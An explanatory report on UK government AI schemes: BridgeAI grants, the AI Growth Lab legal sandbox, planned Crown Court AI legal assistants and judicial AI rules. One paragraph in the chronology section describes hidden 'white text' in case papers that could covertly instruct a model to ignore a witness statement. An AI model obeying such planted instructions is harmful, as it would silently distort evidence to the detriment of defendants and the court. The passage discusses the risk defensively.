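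In DSIT's survey, the most common barrier to adopting AI was the lack of an identified use, cited by 71% of firms, while 60% cited limited skills. A grant does little about the first barrier if firms must already have a use in mind to apply. Matching firms with developers can do more. In the Innovation Exchange, a customer needed only a problem, and developers proposed the uses. The new fund could reach firms that do not know where to start if it works the same way. But if Innovate UK waits for ready-made pairs of firms to apply, it will mostly fund those that have already identified a use.

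BridgeAI's courses and advisers address the lack of skills more directly than its grants do, although projects in the Innovation Exchange had to include training or written guidance for the customer.

Grants are best suited to the problem of cost. In the same survey, 90% of large organisations and 72% of micro-businesses called high cost a significant barrier. These figures can't be based on the same group of firms as the 71%, because cost would then be the most common barrier, and the government says it is not. They may cover only the firms that had already named cost as a barrier.

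The number of grants is also small compared with the government's ambitions. At the first phase's average of £179,000, £100 million would pay for about 560 projects involving some 1,100 organisations. In January the government said the expanded programme would help "thousands of businesses" before the end of this Parliament. Most of them would have to get advice or training instead of a grant. The government's evidence suggests this could work, since firms learn well from their peers and sector-specific support does more than general schemes.

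### Evidence from a similar grant

No independent evaluation of BridgeAI appears to have been published. The nearest equivalent is DSIT's *Evaluation of the Flexible AI Upskilling Fund* (2026), carried out by the research company Ipsos. The fund paid up to half the cost of AI training for small and medium-sized firms in professional and business services.

DSIT had planned a randomised controlled trial, awarding grants at random so that researchers could attribute later differences between firms with and without grants to the money. Too few firms applied, so Ipsos instead surveyed 73 businesses and 106 employees and held 36 interviews. It has not yet reported any effect on productivity, but plans to study this later using official data on the firms.

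The fund was meant to reach 2,000 businesses, but only 553 applied. DSIT approved 327, and 181 claimed the money. They received £381,096 in total, about 5% of the £7.4 million available. Some firms struggled to find suitable courses by themselves, and some smaller firms found the application too much work for the sums on offer. Ipsos also found that many of the firms it reached were already committed to training their staff in AI, so the fund probably paid for some training that would have happened anyway.

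BridgeAI has had no such trouble giving out money, and its matching service saves firms some of the searching. But it could easily have the same problem of paying for things firms would have done anyway, especially in sectors that already use AI. Innovate UK warns applicants that high-scoring projects can miss out because the money has run out. Comparing those firms with similar ones that won grants would give it a much better estimate of what the grants achieve than asking the winners.

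### Responsible use and the next competitions

Innovate UK asks for responsible use of AI, mostly when firms apply. Its rules for the Innovation Exchange excluded projects that failed to comply with sector regulations, data governance policies or AI ethics standards. Applicants also had to explain how they would protect data and reduce bias, and assessors scored their answers. The competition for training tools gave responsible AI less weight, as one of nine points in a single question. Another question covered wider effects, including whether the project might displace jobs.

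Neither competition's eligibility rules required an independent check of the finished tool or required the customer to consult its staff. These omissions were less risky for proofs of concept than they will be in live operations, where errors can affect customers and workers. BSI's training could help firms manage these risks, but it is voluntary, and only 37 organisations had gained its AI management qualification by the end of 2025.

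No competition from the new £100 million fund appears to have opened by early December 2026, but Innovate UK has continued to run others. Its *AI Champions* competition, which shares its name with the government's sector advisers, offers grants for projects costing £150,000 to £250,000. Its *Investor Partnerships* (2026) opened on 1 September with up to £15 million for telecoms and semiconductors. That money comes from two of the departments that took over DSIT's work, so the reorganisation has not stopped new grants altogether.

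UKRI is due to update *Future research and innovation funding opportunities*, its timeline of planned competitions, in December, though it does not announce every competition there in advance. Innovation Exchange projects started just over five months after the competition opened. On the same timetable, if a BridgeAI competition opened in January 2027, firms would start testing AI in June at the earliest.

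## The AI Growth Lab for legal services

The AI Growth Lab is a sandbox, a supervised trial in which a firm tests a product with the regulators whose rules apply to it, with or without some rules relaxed. Unlike BridgeAI, which pays firms to test AI products, the Lab offers no money.

Ministers use the name "AI Growth Lab" for two schemes. The advisory Lab that Reeves launched in June offers guidance on existing rules but does not relax them. The statutory Lab would let the government suspend or change rules for a limited time, but it cannot begin until Parliament passes a new law.

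The UK government originally proposed the statutory version. In October 2025, its *New blueprint for AI regulation could speed up planning approvals* described sandboxes in which individual regulations are "temporarily switched off or tweaked". DSIT's *AI Growth Lab call for evidence* then invited views until 2 January 2026. A minister told the House of Lords in March that the responses would inform legislation, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Growth Lab* (2026). The advisory version needs no new law, so the government could start it first.

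The table compares the two. The details of the statutory Lab come from the UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), a guide for businesses published in July.

| | Advisory Lab | Statutory Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Existing law | The planned Regulating for Growth Bill |
| Rules during a trial | Unchanged | Some suspended or modified for a limited time |
| What a firm receives | Joint guidance from regulators | Permission to test in the live market under modified rules |
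| After the trial | Regulators consider whether their rules should change | The government can seek to make the change permanent |
| Sectors | Legal services first | Any sector |
| Position in early December 2026 | First participants due to have started | Bill apparently not yet introduced |

### A conveyancing tool in the Lab

Conveyancing is the legal work of transferring a property from seller to buyer. In the UK government's *Illustrative use cases for the Legal Services AI Growth Lab*, a conveyancing firm has an idea for an AI tool that reads the sales pack, the set of documents a seller provides, and highlights problems or inconsistencies. The conveyancer then decides whether to ask for more information, when to warn the buyer, or whether the inconsistency is easy to resolve.

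The firm would apply to the Lab itself. Any type of organisation established in the UK, or with a branch there, could apply. SRA's *Applications open for government's Advisory AI Growth Lab in legal services* lists law firms, AI developers, public bodies and unregulated providers among those eligible. Applicants needed both a new product and a regulatory question. The product did not have to be finished, but Legal Futures' *Legal Services AI Growth Lab opens doors for applications* reports that proposals had to be developed enough for the firm to take part "at pace", so a firm with only a concept might have struggled to get in.

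This firm wants to show users why the tool has flagged an issue, and to work out whether and how to assure them that other common problems are absent. The second task is harder and matters more to the buyer. The MoJ expects such a tool to find issues in minutes rather than hours, but much of the time saved would be lost if the conveyancer still had to read the whole pack in case the tool had missed something.

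The Council for Licensed Conveyancers (CLC), which regulates specialist property lawyers, would probably answer most of the firm's questions. A solicitors' practice would deal with the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) instead. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, could advise on the personal data in the packs.

The firm would receive support mostly through conversation. The UK government's *AI Growth Lab*, a page on its grants website, lists discussions of regulatory issues, clarification of existing requirements and chances to explore how regulation applies to the product. The exact support depends on the problem. Participation is free, but the firm would have to pay for its own development and testing.

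If the tool then missed a boundary dispute and a buyer lost money, the firm could not use its place in the Lab as a defence. The terms exclude any "safe harbour", which would protect firms from penalties if they met set conditions. They also exclude letters of comfort, in which a regulator gives written assurance about how it expects to treat a firm. The UK government's launch notice, *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services*, adds that legal requirements "will remain the same". The conveyancer and the firm would therefore still have to answer to the client and the regulator. If they had bought the tool, they might recover some of the loss from the supplier, depending on the contract.

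Garfield.Law is an AI-driven firm that helps small businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court. The government says a regulated solicitor supervises the service and "remains fully accountable" for it, but does not explicitly say whether the same applies to the conveyancing tool.

### What each regulator does

The SRA regulates solicitors and law firms in England and Wales, so it will answer questions about matters such as client confidentiality and professional supervision. Its chief executive, Sarah Rapson, said it wanted to help innovators "understand and navigate regulatory requirements" while maintaining trust in legal services.

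The Legal Services Board (LSB) oversees the SRA and the CLC and does not usually deal with individual law firms. Its main contribution may come after the trials, when it plans to consider with the regulators it oversees what changes, if any, their rules need. Firms in the advisory Lab might therefore get a rule changed, but only one the regulators control, since they cannot change an Act of Parliament.

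The ICO, which regulates data protection across the economy, published a statement on the Lab by William Malcolm, its executive director for regulatory risk and innovation (ICO, 2026). Malcolm called support for responsible AI innovation "a priority and a duty" and promised to look for practical solutions that "remove roadblocks while ensuring that people's rights are respected". He also said the pilot would assure the public that firms were meeting regulatory standards. The published terms give little basis for that assurance, because participation does not amount to approval or endorsement. A firm's place in the Lab is therefore not evidence to clients that its product is safe.

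Bringing the regulators together is probably the most useful part of the scheme. In another of the government's examples, a large law firm wants to use old client files to train an AI tool for conveyancing and family law. It has read each regulator's guidance but can't tell how the requirements fit together, or in what order to deal with them. In the Lab, it can ask the SRA, the CLC and the ICO together.

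### Advice, not a testing facility

The MoJ gave a grander description of the scheme. Its press release, *Legal innovation to be supercharged by new AI Growth project*, announced "state-of-the-art testing environments" where companies could try out software securely. The LSB similarly wrote of testing products "in real-world conditions under regulatory supervision". But the published terms support the press release's later promise of "clearer, joined-up guidance within existing rules". They offer no computing power, test data or secure system. A firm can test its product while it is in the Lab, but only under existing law.

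*The UK's AI Growth Lab*, by the law firm Howard Kennedy, also concludes that the Lab changes no rules but gives innovators and regulators a way to communicate. It adds that regulators benefit by learning how firms use AI in practice and where their own rules are unclear.

Applications to the Lab opened on 3 August, but some early accounts described a firm as already taking part. In June the LSB wrote that a conveyancing firm "is using the sandbox" to test the sales-pack tool, and Today's Conveyancer's *DSIT launch AI Growth Lab targeting legal services innovation* listed the same firm among projects "currently taking part". The government had labelled the case illustrative. Garfield.Law is a real firm, but the SRA had authorised it before the Lab began.

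The trials of AI legal assistants for the Crown Court appear to be separate from the Lab. SCL's *UK government unveils new AI initiatives for the legal sector* (2026) covers them as different projects and reports that the trials will take place in "tightly controlled environments". The MoJ's press release on the Lab also treats the court plans as a separate announcement. Public bodies can apply to the Lab, so the MoJ could in principle take a regulatory question there, but the announcements don't mention any plan to do so.

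### The case for sandboxes

The government wants to relax rules because it says some products cannot be sold, or even properly trialled, under laws written before they existed. Businesses told the government that they faced high costs and long waits for approval before they could begin testing, and that different regulators interpreted rules inconsistently.

In the statutory Lab, the government would identify a law that blocks innovation and legislate for a sandbox. Businesses would then apply, agree the scope and safeguards of a trial, and test their products under supervision. Officials would collect evidence, and the government would decide whether to seek a permanent change in the law.

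This argument is weaker for the sales-pack tool. In describing the tool, the government names no law that stops the firm from building or using it. The firm needs to know how to satisfy its regulator and reassure users, and advice is enough for that. Suspending a rule would help only if the discussions revealed one that blocked the tool.

The UK's best-known precedent is the sandbox that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the financial regulator, opened about ten years ago. Kingman and Vadera (2026), in *Taming Leviathan*, cite it as an example of good regulation because it helps new financial businesses test products under agreed safeguards before a wider launch. Carr (2026), who spent three years developing proposals for a more ambitious bill on regulators, calls it "world-leading" in *The Regulating For Growth Bill* and thinks a general sandbox power is overdue.

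The FCA's experience makes it more plausible that supervised trials can work, but it is an imperfect guide to the AI Growth Lab. The FCA works alone in a sector it knows, while the statutory Lab would have several regulators jointly supervise products that span their responsibilities.

According to Privacy Laws & Business' *New regulatory sandbox powers*, the government also cites schemes in Singapore and Canada. In its notes on the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for legislation, it credits them with raising investor confidence and bringing products to market sooner. These are benefits to businesses and do not show whether customers were better off.

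Garfield.Law provides the closest evidence from legal services. The firm worked out with the SRA how its model could comply with the rules, added controls against inaccurate outputs and agreed how the regulator would monitor it. This suggests that early discussions can bring a new service to market without relaxing any rules, and that a firm with questions for only one regulator may not need the Lab.

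### Objections to relaxing the rules

Critics worry most that people will lose legal protections during a trial. In the March debate, a member of the House of Lords asked whether safety obligations would be among the red lines for sandboxes. Westminster Brief's *AI Growth Lab* records the minister's answer that powers to modify rules would come with "robust safeguards to protect fundamental rights and safety". The July guide adds time limits, regulatory oversight and the ability to pause or stop a trial. These promises are sensible but general, and the wording of the Bill will determine which protections ministers can suspend and whether a customer harmed in a trial can still claim compensation.

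Luke Scanlon of the law firm Pinsent Masons said there needed to be more clarity about liability "if something goes wrong", and that businesses would be more likely to invest if they had it. In the advisory Lab, the ordinary law determines whether a firm must pay compensation. If the government suspends a rule, liability could be less clear, because a firm might argue that it had met every requirement that still applied.

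Duhs, a data protection lawyer at Bates Wells who was the government's lead negotiator on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, warns that declining to enforce laws in a sandbox could conflict with the UK's constitution, according to IAPP's *The potential and perils of the UK's AI Growth Labs proposal*. Duhs sees the plan to "switch off" legislation as part of a wider shift of power from Parliament to ministers.

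Carr acknowledges that the Bill may contain a very broad "Henry VIII power", which allows ministers to change Acts of Parliament through secondary legislation, and hopes that it does. Carr argues that Parliament has too little time to keep laws up to date. For example, private electric scooters are still illegal on public roads years after the Department for Transport proposed a bill to deal with them. This is a good argument for a faster procedure, but a weaker one for making a relaxed rule permanent with little scrutiny. A short trial with a few carefully supervised firms may not show what would happen if every firm followed the new rule.

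Regulators may not know how much risk ministers want them to accept. TEN Policy Updates' *London Tech Week 2026* (2026) reports that Parliament's Public Accounts Committee criticised the Treasury for asking regulators to take more risks without explaining what "risk appetite" it expected. In July, the UK government's *Regulation action plan progress report* (2026) promised guidance tailored to each sector in place of "one‑size‑fits‑all guidance". This only partly answers the criticism, since tailored guidance could still leave unclear which risks are acceptable. Carr doubts that a single document from ministers can undo caution built up over many years.

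Sandboxes can also add to the complexity they are supposed to reduce. The government says its process will be "low-burden", but its guide sets out nine steps, including legislation before businesses can apply. Carr expects the Bill to make regulation more complicated overall, even if it helps regulators adapt faster. Kingman and Vadera would give the work to a new UK Innovation Office, which would combine existing schemes, oversee trials under modified rules and ensure that successful trials led to reforms. A single office could spare firms from dealing with several schemes, but creating it would also require legislation. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, argued in March for a single AI bill covering all sectors instead of separate measures.

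### How far the two schemes have got

Applications for the advisory Lab closed on 27 September. The government planned to choose participants by 30 October and start work with them on 2 November. MLex's *Legal services providers get UK govt advisory sandbox for AI deployment* (2026) reported that the first group would have 10 to 12 participants, with support for up to nine months. The scheme closes on 30 July 2027. The government does not appear to have named any participants by early December, so it is unclear whether the Lab started on time.

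MLex attributed the August call for applications to the business department, which supports the view that this department took over DSIT's work with private firms. The MoJ is also involved. In June, it expected other sectors to join the Lab before the end of 2026.

The statutory Lab is further behind. The King's Speech in May included the Regulating for Growth Bill, which Pinsent Masons expected ministers to introduce within months (*King's Speech*). On 8 June, Reeves promised to legislate for AI Growth Labs in the autumn. Healey, the new Chancellor, kept the Bill but spoke of powers "ready to deploy next year", according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026). That announcement listed medical treatments, delivery robots, defence technology and self-steering ships as possible uses. It did not mention the AI Growth Lab, although the July guide had.

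Ministers do not appear to have introduced the Bill by early December. Even after it becomes law, the government will have to legislate for each sandbox and then take applications, so a legal AI product is unlikely to be tested under relaxed rules before the second half of 2027.

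## AI legal assistants for the Crown Court

By early December 2026 the advisory AI Growth Lab had taken applications, but the AI legal assistants that Lammy announced in June do not appear to have reached a first trial. The MoJ has published only a few sentences about them, so existing legal AI products are the best guide to how they would work.

### What the MoJ announced

The MoJ intends to work with legal experts and AI companies to develop the assistants for legal research and case analysis, according to the UK government's press release of 9 June. Scottish Legal News' *England: Judges to test AI assistants in bid to speed up Crown Court cases* reported that officials thought of them as digital paralegals that would summarise documents, look up precedents and manage case files. Ministers believed the technology could save thousands of hours of preparation but do not appear to have published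 a calculation to support this.

In the controlled trials, the software will have to meet the standard that judges and lawyers require. When Channel 4 News asked about AI inventing things, Lammy said, "It can go wrong. Of course it can," and added that this was why pilots mattered. The Justice Gap's *Justice Secretary announces plans to integrate AI into Crown Courts* (2026) reports the exchange and also places the tests in the AI Growth Lab, which is probably a mistake because the Lab offers only advice.

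The Law Gazette, a magazine for solicitors, reported on the day of the announcement that the MoJ had yet to confirm a timetable or the participants. The department wanted the assistants running as soon as possible but said testing would take priority. No later announcement appears to have confirmed either the timetable or the participants.

| Detail | What the MoJ gave in June | Position in early December |
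|---|---|---|
| Supplier | "Leading AI developers", without names | Still no name |
| Budget | Nothing | Still no figure |
| Pilot courts | Nothing | Still no location |
| Dates | As soon as possible, after testing | Still no date |
| Pass criteria | A "high bar", without a definition | Nothing from the MoJ, though judges have set conditions for the tools they use themselves |

Two later developments are separate from the AI legal assistants. In October the MoJ began piloting virtual courts in London and Sheffield, a separate measure to reduce delays, as Scottish Legal News reported in *England: MoJ trials virtual courts as jury trial reforms face Commons scrutiny*. *Government highlights unregulated firms aiding justice with AI* (Rose, 2026) reports that on 4 December the government cited four companies, three of them unregulated, as examples of AI improving access to justice. Those are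 private businesses, so their success would not show that the MoJ had built anything for the Crown Court.

### Judges, lawyers or court staff

Reports differ on who will use the assistants. Scottish Legal News wrote in June that judges would get them, while the MoJ's press release describes support for "legal professionals and staff". The press release is better evidence because it is the department's own wording and covers judges separately, as users of the listing tool. Scottish Legal News probably treated the two tools as one. The planned users are therefore lawyers and court staff.

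It is less clear which lawyers would use the assistants. The Crown Prosecution Service, which is independent of the Ministry of Justice, brings most Crown Court cases. Defence lawyers mostly work in private practice, and the ministry pays many of them through legal aid. The ministry would have to persuade both sides to use its software, or limit it to people who work for the courts. If only the prosecution had an assistant, it could prepare faster than the defence, and defendants could fairly complain.

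Judges may get something similar later, but ministers cannot simply give it to them. In December 2025 Baroness Levitt, a justice minister, told Parliament that the independent judiciary had its own procedures and policies on AI, according to Parallel Parliament's *Courts* (2025). The judges' rules also cover tools that other people use on their behalf, so they would apply if court staff used an assistant to summarise a case for a judge.

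### From case papers to a draft

Most legal assistants combine a search system with a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. A language model working alone writes from patterns it learned in training, and it can produce the name of a case that sounds right but does not exist. Developers reduce this risk by giving the model real documents to write from, a method they call retrieval-augmented generation. It usually works like this:

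1. The software converts the case papers into text, including scanned pages, and splits them into short passages.
2. It turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers.
3. The user asks a question, and the search system finds the closest passages in the case papers and in a library of legislation and judgments.
4. The language model receives the question together with those passages, and drafts an answer with a reference for each point.
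5. A person opens the references, checks the draft and corrects it.

Newer models can read hundreds of pages at once or search repeatedly, so less depends on a single search. The last step still matters, because a model can attach a real reference to a sentence the source does not support.

The MoJ has not said which design it will choose. According to *Using artificial intelligence to improve justice services* (O'Reilly, 2026), HM Courts and Tribunals Service requires its AI systems to be "grounded in our own data". The service would probably have to run the assistants in court buildings, and its requirement favours a system that retrieves documents over a chatbot that answers from its training data.

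### A chronology from three witness statements

A chronology, a typical piece of routine case analysis, lists the events of a case in order and gives the source of each. Suppose someone punched a man outside a pub on a Friday night, and the prosecution has three witness statements. The barman says the fight happened at ten past eleven. A passer-by saw it "just after midnight". The victim remembers arguing with Mark inside the pub, and says that Mark's friend punched him outside half an hour later.

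A good assistant would list the argument and the punch separately. It would give both times for the punch, put the later one under Saturday, and note that the witnesses disagree. The lawyer would then know to look for camera footage that might settle the time.

Errors could enter at every stage:

| Stage | Possible error | Who could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Converting scans | The software reads 11.10 as 1.10 | Anyone who opens the original page |
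| Search | It misses the passer-by's statement, and the disagreement disappears | A lawyer who has read all three statements |
| Drafting | The model names Mark as the attacker | A lawyer who checks the entry against the victim's statement, or the defence |
| Drafting | The model presents the punch by Mark's friend as an established fact | The defence or the judge |
| Checking | A busy lawyer approves the draft without opening the sources | The other side or the judge, perhaps only at trial |

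The missing statement is the most dangerous of these errors because a lawyer could check every entry in the chronology against its source and find them all correct. To notice the gap, the lawyer would already have to know the papers, which the assistant should save them from reading. Developers could reduce the problem by making the software list every document in the case and show which ones contributed nothing to the chronology.

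Someone could also cause an omission on purpose. UK Human Rights Blog's *The Latest Judicial Guidance on AI* (2025) lists "white text" among the risks judges now have to consider. This is text that a computer can read but a person cannot see, such as white letters on a white page. A party could use it to secretly instruct the model to ignore a particular statement. The assistant would be safer if it read only an image of the visible page, though instructions in small print would still get through.

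### Fabricated citations and the Ayinde ruling

The best-known failures of legal AI are in legal research, the other task the MoJ has in mind. A fabricated citation is an AI-generated reference to a case or quotation that does not exist. In June 2025 the High Court considered two sets of fabricated citations together, in a ruling lawyers call Ayinde after the first case.

In the first case, a barrister challenging Haringey council over a homeless man's housing cited five cases that did not exist. The barrister denied using AI and gave an explanation that the judges rejected. In the second, an £89 million claim against Qatar National Bank, the claimant's lawyers cited 45 cases, of which 18 did not exist, matching The Justice Gap's figure of 40%. The client had done the research with AI tools, and the solicitor had relied on it without checking it.

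The judges ruled that freely available tools such as ChatGPT were not capable of reliable legal research. They did not ban AI, but lawyers who use it have a professional duty to check its results against authoritative sources, such as the official database of judgments, before relying on them. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators. It did not start contempt of court proceedings, but warned that other lawyers might face them. It also told the profession's leaders that guidance alone was not enough, and that law firms and barristers' chambers had to take practical steps to make people follow it.

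Software can now prevent much of what went wrong in Ayinde. An assistant with access to a full library of judgments can look up each case before showing it to the user, and reject any it cannot find. A real case cited for something it did not decide is harder to detect, because the citation passes the automatic check and the user has to read the judgment to find the mistake.

### Tests of accuracy

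Early tests of commercial tools found many errors of this second kind. *Hallucination-Free?*, by Magesh, Surani and colleagues, tested several research tools in 2024 on 202 questions about American law. An answer counted as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. Products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4, a general model without a legal library. Access to real documents reduced hallucinations, but by less than some advertising had suggested.

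Those rates are out of date, because developers have since replaced the models behind the 2024 tools several times. Later tests were more favourable. In February 2025 Vals AI, an American company that evaluates AI products, compared legal tools with lawyers on several tasks. On chronologies the best tool scored about 80%, the same as the lawyers. In October 2025 the company tested four AI products on 200 research questions about American law. The products scored between 74% and 78% overall, while lawyers scored 69%.

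The comparison with lawyers is useful because people also miss documents and misread judgments, especially when short of time, but it doesn't show whether an assistant would be safe in the Crown Court. American research questions are a poor substitute for English criminal papers, in which witnesses contradict each other and much of the evidence may be transcripts or phone messages. An average score also gives trivial and serious mistakes similar weight. If an assistant made a serious error in 1% of the Crown Court's 30,000 trials a year, 300 trials would be affected.

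The most relevant tests since then are pilots run by judges. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) reports that they covered summaries, transcription, redaction, chronologies and document analysis, among other tasks. The pilots examined how reliable the tools were, how much human checking they needed and how they handled sensitive material. These are the right questions, and the work on chronologies is close to what the MoJ wants its assistants to do. But the judiciary does not appear to have published the number of documents it tested or the error rates, so lawyers outside the pilots cannot tell how well the tools performed.

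In its own trials, the MoJ will have to count omissions as well as visible mistakes, and include the time lawyers spend checking the output. If a lawyer needs six hours to write a chronology and four to check one from an assistant, the tool saves only two hours, even if it produces the draft in seconds. In the fairest test, lawyers with and without the assistant would work from the same papers, and assessors would mark the results without knowing which lawyers had used it.

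### What judges may use AI for

The judiciary first published guidance on AI in December 2023 and updated it twice in 2025. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) sets out the main risks, ways to reduce them and examples of possible uses. According to the law firm Wiggin's *AI and the Judiciary*, the guidance says AI may help judges summarise long texts and do administrative work, but warns against using it for legal research or analysis.

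The MoJ named research and case analysis as the two tasks for its assistants, but judges' published guidance advises against using AI for these tasks. That guidance is for judges, while the assistants are for lawyers and staff. A purpose-built system with a legal library is also safer than the public chatbots that judges had reason to worry about. Still, judges have to accept the software before it can enter their courts. Good results from the trials would give them a reason to change their advice.

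Judges do use AI for narrower tasks. In April, Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, explained how it helps them anonymise judgments, as New Law Journal reported in *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026). The judge writes the judgment as normal, and the AI then suggests changes for an anonymised version, which the judge can accept or ignore. This is a good use because the judge already knows the text and can quickly spot a bad suggestion. Mistakes are harder to spot in an AI summary of unfamiliar papers.

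On 9 October 2026 the judiciary added more formal rules. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* guides senior judges as they work with the courts service and the MoJ on adopting AI. It applies to tools used "by or on behalf of the judiciary". Scottish Legal News' *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI* summarises its main requirements:

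- AI must not decide the outcome of a case or displace the judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion.
- The responsible judge must review, verify and approve any AI output used in judicial work, and remains fully accountable for it.
- Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK, protect it to the standard that large organisations expect and have no access to the web.
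- A steering group chaired by the lead judge for AI must assess the legal, ethical, operational, security and data protection issues before a new product or use can go ahead.

The ban on web access keeps unreliable websites out of the answers and makes it harder for confidential papers to leak. It also means a research tool would need its own library of current law, which someone would have to update as courts decide new cases.

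The rule on responsibility makes clear who is responsible for a mistake, but it does not make the mistake easier to find. In the pub case, a judge could check every entry in the chronology and still not know about the passer-by. The prosecution and defence would be more likely to notice the omission if they saw the chronology, so sharing AI-generated summaries with both sides would be a useful extra safeguard.

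Officials have described the limits on AI in different ways. In June the MoJ stressed that AI would play no part in judicial decision-making, according to Scottish Legal News. O'Reilly, writing for the courts service four days before Lammy's speech, expected that AI might in future assist with "certain aspects" of judicial decisions, though not replace judges in final determinations. The position statement is closer to O'Reilly's version, since it lets AI support decisions but not replace the judge. That version is also more realistic, because a summary affects what a judge notices first, even if the judge then makes every decision alone.

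### Rules for officials and lawyers

The Ministry of Justice's AI plan predates the assistants. Computer Weekly reported that in August 2025 the department had hired a chief AI officer as part of a three-year programme. Under the *AI action plan for justice* (2025), that officer leads a Justice AI Unit, which coordinates the work, and a steering group from across the department oversees it. Officials follow a "Scan, Pilot, Scale" method, in which they look for promising uses, try them on a small scale and extend those that work. On the published evidence, the assistants have not got beyond the scanning stage.

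The plan also promises an AI and Data Ethics Framework, which the MoJ developed with the Alan Turing Institute around five principles: sustainability, accountability, fairness, explainability and responsible use of data. A framework like this helps a project team ask early on, for example, whether the software makes more mistakes with statements from people who speak little English. It doesn't set a maximum error rate, so it cannot supply the missing pass criteria.

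The courts service has nine principles of its own. Some restate existing duties, such as obeying the law and protecting privacy. Under others, people should be able to understand how an AI system works and contest its outputs, and the service will publish relevant information about the systems it uses. Under these, if court staff had used an assistant in the pub case, the defendant should be able to find out and challenge the chronology. O'Reilly does not explain how a challenge would work or how quickly anyone would have to respond, though a defendant would need an answer before the trial ended.

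Under the judges' guidance, all legal representatives are already responsible for the material they put before a court and must ensure that it is accurate, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Updated Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders*. The guidance also notes that lawyers have used some kinds of AI for years without difficulty, for example to sort large numbers of electronic documents. After Ayinde, a barrister who filed a fabricated citation from an MoJ assistant would be unlikely to escape blame on the grounds that the government had supplied the software.

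The newest proposal comes from the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure. In October it recommended that people should declare to the court any use of AI in preparing witness statements and expert reports (Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026)). The recommendation would not apply to the Crown Court. The reasons for it are at least as strong there, because a jury may have to decide whether to believe a witness, and AI can change the words in a statement without changing the facts. No equivalent rule for criminal cases appears to have been proposed alongside the assistants.

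### How much of the backlog software could remove

The Ministry of Justice's *Criminal court statistics quarterly* (2026) reported a Crown Court backlog of 80,203 cases at the end of 2025, which the ministry has since revised to 80,462. The latest count, in the ministry's *Courts data* (2026), is 80,829 on 30 June 2026, more than twice the number before the pandemic. New figures are due on 10 December.

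| Year | Cases received | Cases completed | Backlog at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 102,487 | 97,373 | 38,341 |
| 2020 | 95,549 | 76,572 | 57,378 |
| 2022 | 94,798 | 90,124 | 63,142 |
| 2024 | 121,659 | 114,237 | 74,472 |
| 2025 | 120,693 | 114,490 | 80,462 |

The pandemic explains the first jump, when courts completed about a fifth fewer cases than in the year before. The more recent growth comes from a gap that already existed in 2019, when the Crown Court received more cases than it completed. Both numbers were 18% higher in 2025.

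The Crown Court backlog showed signs of improving in early 2026. The Criminal Bar Association's *Crown Court Backlogs Stabilise* (2026) welcomed the first quarterly fall since 2023, with sharper falls in four regions. But between April and June the court received 28,234 cases and completed 27,837, so the backlog grew again, though slowly.

To return to the 2019 level in five years, the Crown Court would have to complete about 9% more cases a year than at its spring 2026 pace, assuming cases arrived no faster than they did then. Casework software could help mainly by getting cases ready sooner. A lawyer who understands the evidence early can advise a client to plead guilty, or can agree with the other side on which witnesses the court needs to hear, and either would save time in court.

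Faster preparation shortens the queue only when a lack of preparation is delaying cases. A trial also needs a courtroom, a judge, a jury and barristers at the same time, and the assistants would not supply any of these. If a barrister prepares a case in half the time but the trial date is still two years away, the victim waits just as long.

The number of ineffective trials, which do not go ahead on the planned day and need a new date, gives some idea of how much AI assistants could help. About 7,500 Crown Court trials were ineffective in 2025. That was 25% of the total, compared with 16% in 2019. Some fail because one side is not ready, which an assistant could help with, but it could not prevent those caused by a sick defendant or a missing witness. Preventing one in ten ineffective trials would save about 750 trial dates a year. That would be worthwhile, but in 2025 the court received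 6,200 more cases than it completed. The assistants might slow the growth of the backlog, but reversing that growth would also require other measures.

Ministers are relying mainly on those other measures. In October Alex Norris, the new Justice Secretary, dropped a plan to hold more trials without juries, saying it would have been "complicated to implement" and would have slowed the other reforms. He still expects backlogs to start falling during this Parliament (Lithgow, 2026, *Court backlogs will still fall despite jury trials U-turn, Alex Norris says*). The government had also removed the cap on the number of days courts could sit. Extra sitting days directly increase the number of hearings, as long as there are enough judges and lawyers.

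### What judges and lawyers have asked for

Lammy and Baroness Carr, the Lady Chief Justice and most senior judge in England and Wales, broadly agree about the purpose of AI in court. Lammy spoke of "augmentation" and said that nobody could replace judges, prosecutors or defence lawyers. Carr told a House of Lords committee the same week that she was "cautiously positive". The Law Gazette reported that she wanted AI "doing the laundry so that judges can do the art". She also said that judges had found submissions from people without lawyers more helpful when those people had used AI. Clear submissions can still contain false citations.

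Lawyers' representatives welcomed the plan with conditions. Andrew Thomas, vice-chair of the Criminal Bar Association, wanted judges, lawyers and investigators to learn the limits of AI before they used it. He also feared that enthusiasm would lead the MoJ to waste its budget, and pointed to the Common Platform, a computer system for criminal cases whose introduction had caused major problems. The comparison is a fair warning against buying software for every court at once, but a weaker objection to a small trial, which could reveal a bad product before the MoJ had spent much on it. The MoJ has not published a budget, so Thomas cannot know whether it plans a small trial or a purchase for every court.

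Ian Jeffery, chief executive of the Law Society, which represents solicitors, argued that technology could not replace funding and extra court staff. The backlog figures support that view. Jeffery also asked the MoJ to evaluate the pilot thoroughly and publish the results. Lammy responded to worries about errors by saying that pilots would find them, but this will reassure lawyers only if they can see the findings. The MoJ does not appear to have promised to publish them for the assistants. The courts service has gone further, at least in principle, by promising to be open about what it learns from AI, including "the limits and risks".

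## The AI listing tool for judges

The AI listing tool would help courts schedule cases. The June press release said judges were "planning" to use such a tool but did not name it. It is very probably J-AI, the "AI listing assistant for judges" that David Lammy announced in February 2026 and that two courts had been piloting since that month.

### How a case gets a trial date

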